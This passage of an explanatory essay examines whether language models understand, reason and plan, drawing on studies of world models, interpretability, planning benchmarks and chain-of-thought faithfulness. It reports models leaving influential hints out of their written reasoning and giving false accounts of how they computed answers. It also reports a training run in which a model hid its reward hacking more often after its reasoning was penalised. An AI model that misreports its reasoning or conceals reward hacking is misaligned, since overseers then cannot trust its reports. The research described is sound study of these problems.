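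A real failure is sometimes evidence against a different capacity from the one being tested. Keller and Eisenmann describe Tomer Ullman's 2023 experiments on whether GPT-3.5 could track people's beliefs. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, but often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated what transparency implied. Those errors are evidence that the model didn't infer from the bag's transparency that she could see inside, and much weaker evidence that it couldn't represent a false belief.

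A defender could use replies like these to explain away every failure, so each reply should come with a prediction that can be tested. If tokens cause the strawberry mistake, a model should count better when someone types the letters separately. If it doesn't, the defender needs another explanation, and after several have failed, the simplest explanation is that the model can't count.

Critics face a similar problem when they choose a test. Changing the names in a familiar story may not rule out memory, but there is no agreed measure of how different a new story must be. Critics must also decide which human habits are part of the capacity they are testing. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a system without this discomfort might still have beliefs.

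### The argument from causal history

Other critics make arguments that don't depend on the model failing. In their 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, Bender and her coauthors argued that a model's training never includes sharing thoughts with a listener, so its text has no communicative intent or model of the reader behind it. On this view, even correct text is not evidence of understanding when it comes from such training.

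Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this history doesn't rule out a model of the reader. A system may predict text better if it represents what the writer wants, and later training on human ratings rewards it for producing what people prefer. They also object that critics often rely on disputed claims about what a mental state requires. For instance, critics can't assume that experience requires a body, because that is an open question in cognitive science.

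Some arguments from causal history make the weaker claim that training already explains what the model writes, so we don't need to appeal to understanding. Like the appeal to simplicity that Ryle's account answers, this argument works only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. A model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has predicted a word, but it may have learned to do so by reasoning. The claim that it can reason also lets us predict that it will succeed on other arguments of this form, which we couldn't predict just from the fact that it was trained on text.

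Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations do compete when a model reports feelings. A model trained on many descriptions of anxiety could write "I'm worried you'll miss your train" whether or not it felt anything, so we can't infer that it was worried from its saying so. This doesn't affect Priya's claim that the model understood when she had to arrive.

To challenge that claim, a critic needs a more specific, testable alternative, such as Tom's suspicion that the model copied the timetable from its training data.

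### Good definitions and bad examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The title refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise and produce examples of the concepts they had defined, and to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

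The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing. They got about 28 per cent of the questions on recognising examples wrong, reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also explain why an exam can be a good test of people but a bad test of models. People misunderstand haiku in only a few of the many conceivable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will reveal this in her definition as well as in her poems. A set of questions is a "keystone" if, among the interpretations people actually have, only the correct one answers every question correctly. A model might pass the same exam with a faulty interpretation that no person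 has.

A model might also have no stable interpretation. To check this, the researchers asked each model for an example and then, in a separate query, whether the example was correct. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning, scored 0.03. This gap suggests that predicting tokens doesn't inevitably produce inconsistency. All these models are now old, so their scores aren't a reliable guide to current ones.

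Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail their tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but some of the tasks involved judging psychological biases in Reddit posts. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with the experts about those posts.

The results show that a model that explains sonnets perfectly may be unable to recognise one, but its correct definition still supports the claim that it understood the question about sonnets. Nobody had to look inside a model to discover this failure. A teacher would use the same kind of evidence against a pupil who had learned a definition by heart, and Ryle would have no reason to object.

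### A network that keeps track of an Othello board

Looking inside a model can also support the claim that it understands. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and flip them over. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the rules. The researchers left out every game that followed one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

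Li compared the model to a crow that listens to two friends calling out their moves in a board game and starts to call out legal moves itself. The friends find that seeds near the crow's perch are laid out like the current board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network with a probe, a small program that learns to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. A simple probe calculates **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the list of numbers inside the network and the probe learns the weights **w** and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A positive score means the fact holds. Simple probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later used simple probes to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, and could read almost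 the whole board.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the network's internal numbers, for instance to flip a disc on its internal board. The network then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal boards in larger and newer models.

This evidence shows that the network learned more than which moves tend to follow which. It supports saying that the network kept track of the discs, at least in the sense that it carried and used information about them. It leaves open whether the network understood Othello as a player does, since one version trained on random legal moves, which did not reward learning how to win. The network also used shortcuts. It relied less on its internal board near the end of a game, and some of its parts simply favoured moves that are common then, such as those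 at the edge.

### The taxi model that lost its place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict well even when its picture of the world is incoherent. They trained models on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path on 97 per cent of new trips. Another model trained on random walks chose a legal turn nearly every time.

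A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has a map of the streets. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead. The model trained on random walks passed only about half the time. The map they drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

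In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported finding an accurate map inside the random-walk model (*World Modeling in Transformers*). They could read 99.6 per cent of intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also edited the model's internal representation of its position, in effect moving it to a different corner one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they used the code for an unrelated corner.

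The model went wrong because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of corners in overlapping patterns of numbers, so when the signal for its true position is weak, the pattern for another corner can become stronger. This happened most on long trips. The training routes started nine moves from the destination, whereas half of the test trips were at least 32 moves long. Corners with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many mix-ups were harmless. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

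The other taxi model fared much worse under the same inspection.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections readable with at least 90 per cent accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets whose far end a probe could identify | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 91.5% |
| Trips completed despite repeated forced detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

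Size doesn't explain the difference. The random-walk model was much larger, but a third model of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, also had a poor map.

A passenger on an ordinary trip would probably have thought that the model with the poor map knew the streets better, because it drives straight to the destination while the model with the good map wanders, as its training routes did. In fact, "It knows the streets" is false of the first model and well supported for the second. It would be unsafe to say of either model, "It will get me there if the road is closed." Ordinary language already distinguishes knowing the streets from reliably finding the way, since we can say that a driver knows a city well but loses his bearings.

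In the 2026 study, Beckmann and colleagues identified the obstacle and found that performance improved when they reduced it, which is evidence that a defence based on competence and performance often lacks. The improvement was only partial on the detour test, where success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

### Internal signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and, for each, describe what a researcher might find inside a model that has it.

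| Kind of understanding | Internal sign | Denial it would defeat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing and affects the output. | "It only matches words." | Whether the model knows much about the thing. |
| Of the state of the world | The model links features into facts, and may update them as things change. | "It doesn't keep track of what is going on." | Whether it would cope outside a small, closed world. |
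| Principled | A compact procedure gives the right answer for a whole class of cases. | "It only memorised the answers." | Whether the model uses the procedure every time. |

Their example of a concept is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

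The clearest example of a principle comes from a tiny network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it was treating numbers as angles. For two numbers *a* and *b*, it scored each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With *k* = 1, the answers on either side score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score. The network therefore added the scores for five different values of *k*, so that only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

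Larger models are less tidy, and Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the answer at about 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5. Some mechanisms also interfere with each other. Researchers have found one that correctly tracks the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to the argument's content can override it. When they do, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as that some apples are institutions.

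Researchers who find memorised answers inside a model haven't shown that it never works anything out. If they find a good procedure, they still need evidence that the model used it to produce a particular reply. Neither finding would settle the question for Searle, who thinks that no program is enough for understanding, or for someone who thinks that understanding requires experience.

Priya's claim was about one timetable, so to refute it by examining the network's inner workings, an engineer would have to find out what produced that timetable. If it was a stored answer for ten o'clock meetings in Leeds, Priya would have good reason to withdraw "it worked out when I had to leave", even if the same network also contained an excellent procedure for subtracting journey times.

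## Whether a model's written reasoning is how it reaches its answer

Priya may feel she doesn't need an engineer to tell her what produced the timetable, because the chatbot showed its working. Before it recommended a train, it wrote that she had to reach the station in Leeds by 9.40, that the journey takes two hours, and that the 7.30 is the last train early enough. Anyone can check those statements, but it is harder to find out whether the model chose the 7.30 by that reasoning.

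Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. They separate how a system reaches its conclusions from how often those conclusions are right, so a correct answer is at most a sign of reasoning. Under this definition, "the model reasoned" can still mean that the model wrote valid steps, that writing those steps led to the answer, or that some process inside the network counts as reasoning, whether or not the model wrote any of it down. A model could remember the 7.30 from a similar timetable and write faultless arithmetic to go with it, or it could work out the time internally without writing any arithmetic.

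### Valid steps in long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple attacked the idea that models write sound reasoning. They gave models four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

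Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude and DeepSeek that write a long chain of thought with versions that don't. The chain of thought didn't help on the easiest puzzles, where the models sometimes did better without it, but it did help on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chain of thought got shorter, although it was well below the length limit. Giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalises.

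Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a plain error in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple's team counted attempts at it as failures. Lawsen also attributed failures on Tower of Hanoi to limits on output length. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, and Claude could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

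The argument that the models ran out of room works for 15 disks but not for eight, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that, with eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at around the fortieth move. Stopping to save space would leave the list unfinished, but it wouldn't explain a wrong move so early. The short programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the procedure is well known and a model could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues did drop the impossible crossing puzzles, but they pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

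Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the obstacle, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often making legal moves back and forth endlessly.

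Results on River Crossing were much better once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings, but the solution is easy to find, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer crossings. The number of steps in a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find, as Lawsen had also argued.

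The Apple study still shows that models from early 2025 wrote valid moves for a while and then made mistakes, sometimes even when they had been given the correct procedure. These mistakes are a real defect in the models' written steps, but they don't make the valid moves an illusion. Most people who know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had no disks to look at. Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for inferring from poor performance that a capacity is missing altogether. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

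### A proof with nothing to copy

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two quantities with similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that for a 13-by-13 table, either quantity has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A standard shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

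Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. In his post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked the result as the year's most important in his field so far.

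Such proofs refute some sceptical claims, including the claim that errors must pile up. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole text, then it gets *T* tokens right with probability *p^T*. Lawsen calculates that the chance of a perfect 10,000-token text is about 37 per cent at 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, and about one in 22,000 at 99.9 per cent. Mondorf and Plank report a theoretical argument of this kind from 2023. The calculation assumes that no mistake is ever corrected. A 70-page proof that passes a checker shows that systems built on language models can get round the problem.

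The proofs also refute the claim that models can produce valid arguments only by repeating ones people have already written, because nobody had written a proof of Valiant's conjecture before. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the approaches of 2025 might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their results still hold for the models they tested without tools, but are no reason to expect such a barrier in language models generally.

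Other doubts remain. A company publishes the proofs its models find, so readers can't infer from them how often the models fail. In June, Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress. He also did not expect anyone, human or machine, to settle the related question of P versus NP in his lifetime. Root.cz reports that by late November his fellow theorist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. Expectations about what models can do have changed quickly because new results bear directly on them.

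The same results don't directly show how a model found a proof. Blindly trying steps until the checker approved a proof can't be the whole explanation, because even an argument of 100 steps with ten options at each step has 10^100 versions, more than any computer could try. Something in the system must have steered it towards useful steps, but the Lean file doesn't show what that was.

Searle could also accept the proof and still deny that the model understood it. The proof checker Lean checks every line, and no one supposes that it knows what a permanent is.

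### Interfering with the working

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic changed models' written steps in several ways to see whether the answers changed too. The table applies their methods to the timetable.

| Change to the chain of thought | With the Leeds timetable | What the result can show |
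|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer. | Stop before any line about the length of the journey. | If the model still picks the 7.30, it didn't need the missing lines. |
| Insert a mistake. | Write that the journey takes three hours. | If the model still picks the 7.30, it took no notice of that line. |
| Reword it. | Write "120 minutes" instead of "two hours". | If the answer changes, something other than the meaning of the words mattered. |
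| Replace it with dots. | Print a row of dots of the same length. | If the model does as well with dots, it needed only the extra computation. |

The results varied widely by type of question. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three of the eight sets of questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without it. Rewording the chain of thought made little difference to accuracy, and dots brought no improvement, so when the text did help, it seems to have been because of its content. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps than smaller ones did, which makes sense if a more capable model can answer more questions without any working.

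A model's written steps can therefore produce its answers in algebra but not its answers to general-knowledge questions. Even when the steps do produce the answer, they may leave out something that influenced it. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A), and then a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) and wrote plausible reasons for it.

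In one of their examples, a model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. Without the pattern, it wrote that Rooney is a footballer, that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and that the sentence is plausible. When the pattern favored the answer "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer in line with the bias, and only one mentioned the pattern.

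Later models with long chains of thought did only slightly better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

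These tests may make written reasoning look less informative than it usually is. A model can adopt a professor's answer without any working, so it doesn't need to write about doing so. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes text that justifies an answer afterwards from text that the model needs in order to compute it. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing things down, the important steps tend to appear in what it writes. Priya could therefore trust the working more for a journey with six connections than for one with a single train, where the model may not need it. A better model, though, may work out all six connections without writing any of them down.

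### A penalty that changed the text

Training can make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does. Developers reward a model for good solutions, but it can also get the reward through a shortcut, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected results. Developers call this reward hacking and try to discourage it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

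*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

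Google's researchers compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the first model's silence. Someone who judged the first model only by its written reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

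The everyday description "it has stopped thinking about cheating" would have been false, or at least unsupported. An engineer could show this just by comparing the reasoning with the code. The case also shows why a faithfulness score for one model is weak evidence about the next, which may have been trained differently. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability didn't yet exist.

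### The case against calling it "thinking"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues think that calling a model's chain of thought "reasoning" or "thinking" encourages people to misread it. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), they argue that a chain of thought reads like a person's notes because models learned from text that people wrote. Developers then typically reward the model for reaching the right final answer. This training favors tokens that make a right answer more likely, whether or not they make sense as an argument.

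Their group's experiments with mazes support this. Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small models to write out the steps of a standard search procedure and then a path through a maze. The steps had exact meanings, so a program could check them. Models trained only on correct steps often wrote invalid steps followed by a correct path. Models trained with steps taken from a different maze found correct paths about as often, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar types of maze. For these models, the written steps could help even when they didn't describe how to solve that maze.

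Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't treat a sensible-looking chain of thought as a reason to trust the answer, or a long one as a sign of effort. This advice is sound, particularly since the experiment with 80 readers found that they were poor at judging which steps depended on which. The argument that "thinking" is the wrong word needs more support. Small models that learned mazes from scratch may not resemble a large model that writes in English, and Lanham's larger models gained nothing when given dots in place of written reasoning. When inserting a wrong journey time into a model's working leads it to choose a different train, the model is using that line to reach its answer.

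A model may have been thinking even if its chain of thought isn't a record of that thinking, just as a person's diary may be a poor record of what she thought about that day. Using a neutral name for the chain of thought, such as "intermediate text", doesn't settle what the network was doing while it generated the text.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research can examine that process directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces certain answers. They mapped which internal features, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, affected which others. They then suppressed or replaced some of these features to see whether the output changed as the map predicted.

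One case was the sum 36 + 59, which Beckmann and Queloz cite. The model had to complete it with no written working. One route gave an estimate of about 92, and the other gave the final digit, 5. Later features combined the two to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Neither route would have been enough alone, because the rough estimate is off by three and the final digit also fits 85 and 105. Together they give the right answer without carrying a digit between columns. The feature for final digits also became active outside written sums, when the model was predicting the year in a journal citation, where the year depends on adding the volume number to the year the journal began.

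When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The network had not done this. The reply matches how schools teach addition and how people explain it in the texts that the model learned from.

After this discovery, we can still say that the network "added" the numbers, since it used both to reach their sum by a method that works for other numbers too. We can also say that it "reasoned", if reasoning means drawing a conclusion from available information. Someone who reserves the word for deliberate steps won't apply it here, but then they also can't apply it to a shopper who sees at a glance that two prices come to more than ten pounds.

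The word applies more clearly to another case in the same study. The researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To answer "Austin", the model had combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, without writing down the step between them. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer. But the swap shows that the intermediate step had an effect, which is what a person would mean by saying that the model worked out the capital from the state.

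The study also found a case where the model's written steps reversed the order of its computation. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally. Its written working gave the cosine as about 0.8, multiplied it by five, and confirmed the answer of 4. Inside the network, the model had started from the 4 in the question and worked back to a value that would lead to it. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. On an easier problem that used the square root of 0.64, the network did compute the root before using it, as in its written steps, but a reader would have found both pieces of working equally convincing.

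### "How did you get that?"

A teacher may ask the everyday question "How did you get 95?" for different reasons. If she wants the pupil to show that 95 is right, "six and nine make fifteen, carry the one" is a good answer, whoever gives it and however they arrived at the number. But she may instead suspect that the pupil copied from a neighbour and want to know what happened, in which case the same words are a claim about the past and can be false.

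Ryle could accept the first of these, because giving a justification isn't the same as reporting a mechanism, and a diagram of a network's features can't show that the justification is bad. But if Priya wants to know what the model did, she is asking about the same event as the Anthropic researchers. "It carried the one" and "it combined an estimate with a final digit" are then competing answers, and the evidence favours the researchers' answer. This conflict doesn't depend on an unusual sense of "carried" or on a philosophical premise about what machines can do.

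Someone could ask the model to write out the column addition before it gives the total. Changing the carried 1 to a 2 might then change the answer. If so, it would be fair to say that the model carried the one in its written work, even if it didn't do so inside the network.

People also explain their choices with reasons that didn't influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choice by features such as knit or weave. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

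In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The participants did not notice most of the swaps. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases rely on common beliefs about what makes someone prefer a thing, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. An outsider who has the same beliefs therefore gives much the same explanation. Claude's account of carrying the one fits this pattern. LaCroix and colleagues describe a technical definition on which a model introspects when it correctly reports something that a stronger model couldn't work out, even with access to the first model's training data. Claude's account doesn't meet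 this definition, because it was incorrect and could have come from any system whose training data included a school arithmetic book.

The comparison has limits. Mondorf and Plank note that psychologists study human reasoning by asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem, which avoids relying on explanations given afterwards. A chain of thought is also produced during the task, whereas Claude's account of the sum came afterwards, like the shoppers' explanations. The failure of that account therefore doesn't show that chains of thought are equally unreliable. However, unlike people who think aloud in a laboratory, a model has been through millions of rounds of training that reward whatever words come before a right answer.

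The stockings study gives us reason to stop believing that the shoppers chose a pair for its knit, but not to conclude that they didn't choose or that people never act for reasons. Claude's false account of its arithmetic likewise doesn't prove that it cannot reason, since the same argument would show that the shoppers couldn't either. But a user who takes the account as a record of what happened makes the same mistake as the shoppers, who believed their own explanations.

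## Whether a model that produces text word by word can plan

When Priya says that the chatbot planned her morning, she suggests that it had the end in mind when it wrote the beginning. Some critics think a language model can't do this because it produces one token at a time. But AI systems now complete research tasks that would take a person half a day, and such work seems to need a plan.

### What the argument leaves out

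A critic who concludes that a model cannot plan because it produces one token at a time must also assume that a system which produces one token at a time can only think about one token at a time. This assumption is false of people, who say one word at a time but may know from the start how a sentence will end.

Cal Newport comes close to stating the premise in an essay that Cappelen and Dever quote, where he writes that ChatGPT applies "the exact same rules for each mechanistic act of grammatical production". The network does use the same weights for every token. But a chess player who plans ahead could also follow the same rule on every turn, such as choosing the move that leads to the best position five moves later.

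Keller and Eisenmann argue that the simplicity of a model's training objective doesn't settle what the model can do internally. There is some reason to expect training on the next token to encourage looking ahead. People wrote most of the training text, and they often choose a word because of what they intend to say later. A model that can predict how a line of verse will end will be better at predicting the words before the ending. The network's structure also allows looking ahead, because at each token it can use the results of its calculations at earlier tokens.

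Producing text in order does prevent a model from going back to delete a bad opening. But the model can write a correction or try out a draft in its chain of thought, and with the right software it can edit a file.

Priya might mean several things by "planned". She might mean that the model produced a valid plan, in this case a timetable that would get her to the meeting. She might mean that it looked ahead, so that it already represented a later line of the timetable internally when it wrote the first. Or, if the chatbot can also book tickets, she might mean that it pursued a goal, for example by booking an earlier train after finding that the operator had cancelled the 7.30. A system could do any one of these without the others.

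### Producing a valid plan

Researchers have tested planning most thoroughly, because a program can check whether a plan is valid. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses problems from Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. In one problem, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, moved the red block to the table, and then put the orange block on the red one. This plan is valid, although the red block didn't need to be moved. GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of 600 such problems, and an older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8 per cent.

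A model might do well on these problems by drawing on what it has read about blocks, so the researchers made versions that replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but it lowered language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the original problems, while none solved even 5 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld, a version with misleading names.

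They also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, then a new model, which wrote a long chain of thought before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the original problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. With the ordinary names, it solved only 23.6 per cent of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made the goal impossible, o1-preview identified the problem as impossible in 27 per cent of cases and wrote out a full plan that couldn't work in 54 per cent.

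Newer models have surpassed these results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3 per cent by itself, but solved all of them when it translated each problem into a formal language and a conventional planner found the solution. In that second case, it is true to say that the system planned, but GPT-5.4's contribution was closer to translation.

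PlanBench's standard problems are small, and models may have been trained on them because they have been public for years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated new problems of eight kinds. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard set. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved in the paper's 2026 version.

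| System | With ordinary names | With random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's chain of thought showed that it sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle despite the random strings, so part of its score may come from familiarity. But on the four kinds of problem it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134. The conventional planners had up to 30 minutes for each problem and are far cheaper to run. Still, language models can now produce valid plans, including some more than 200 steps long.

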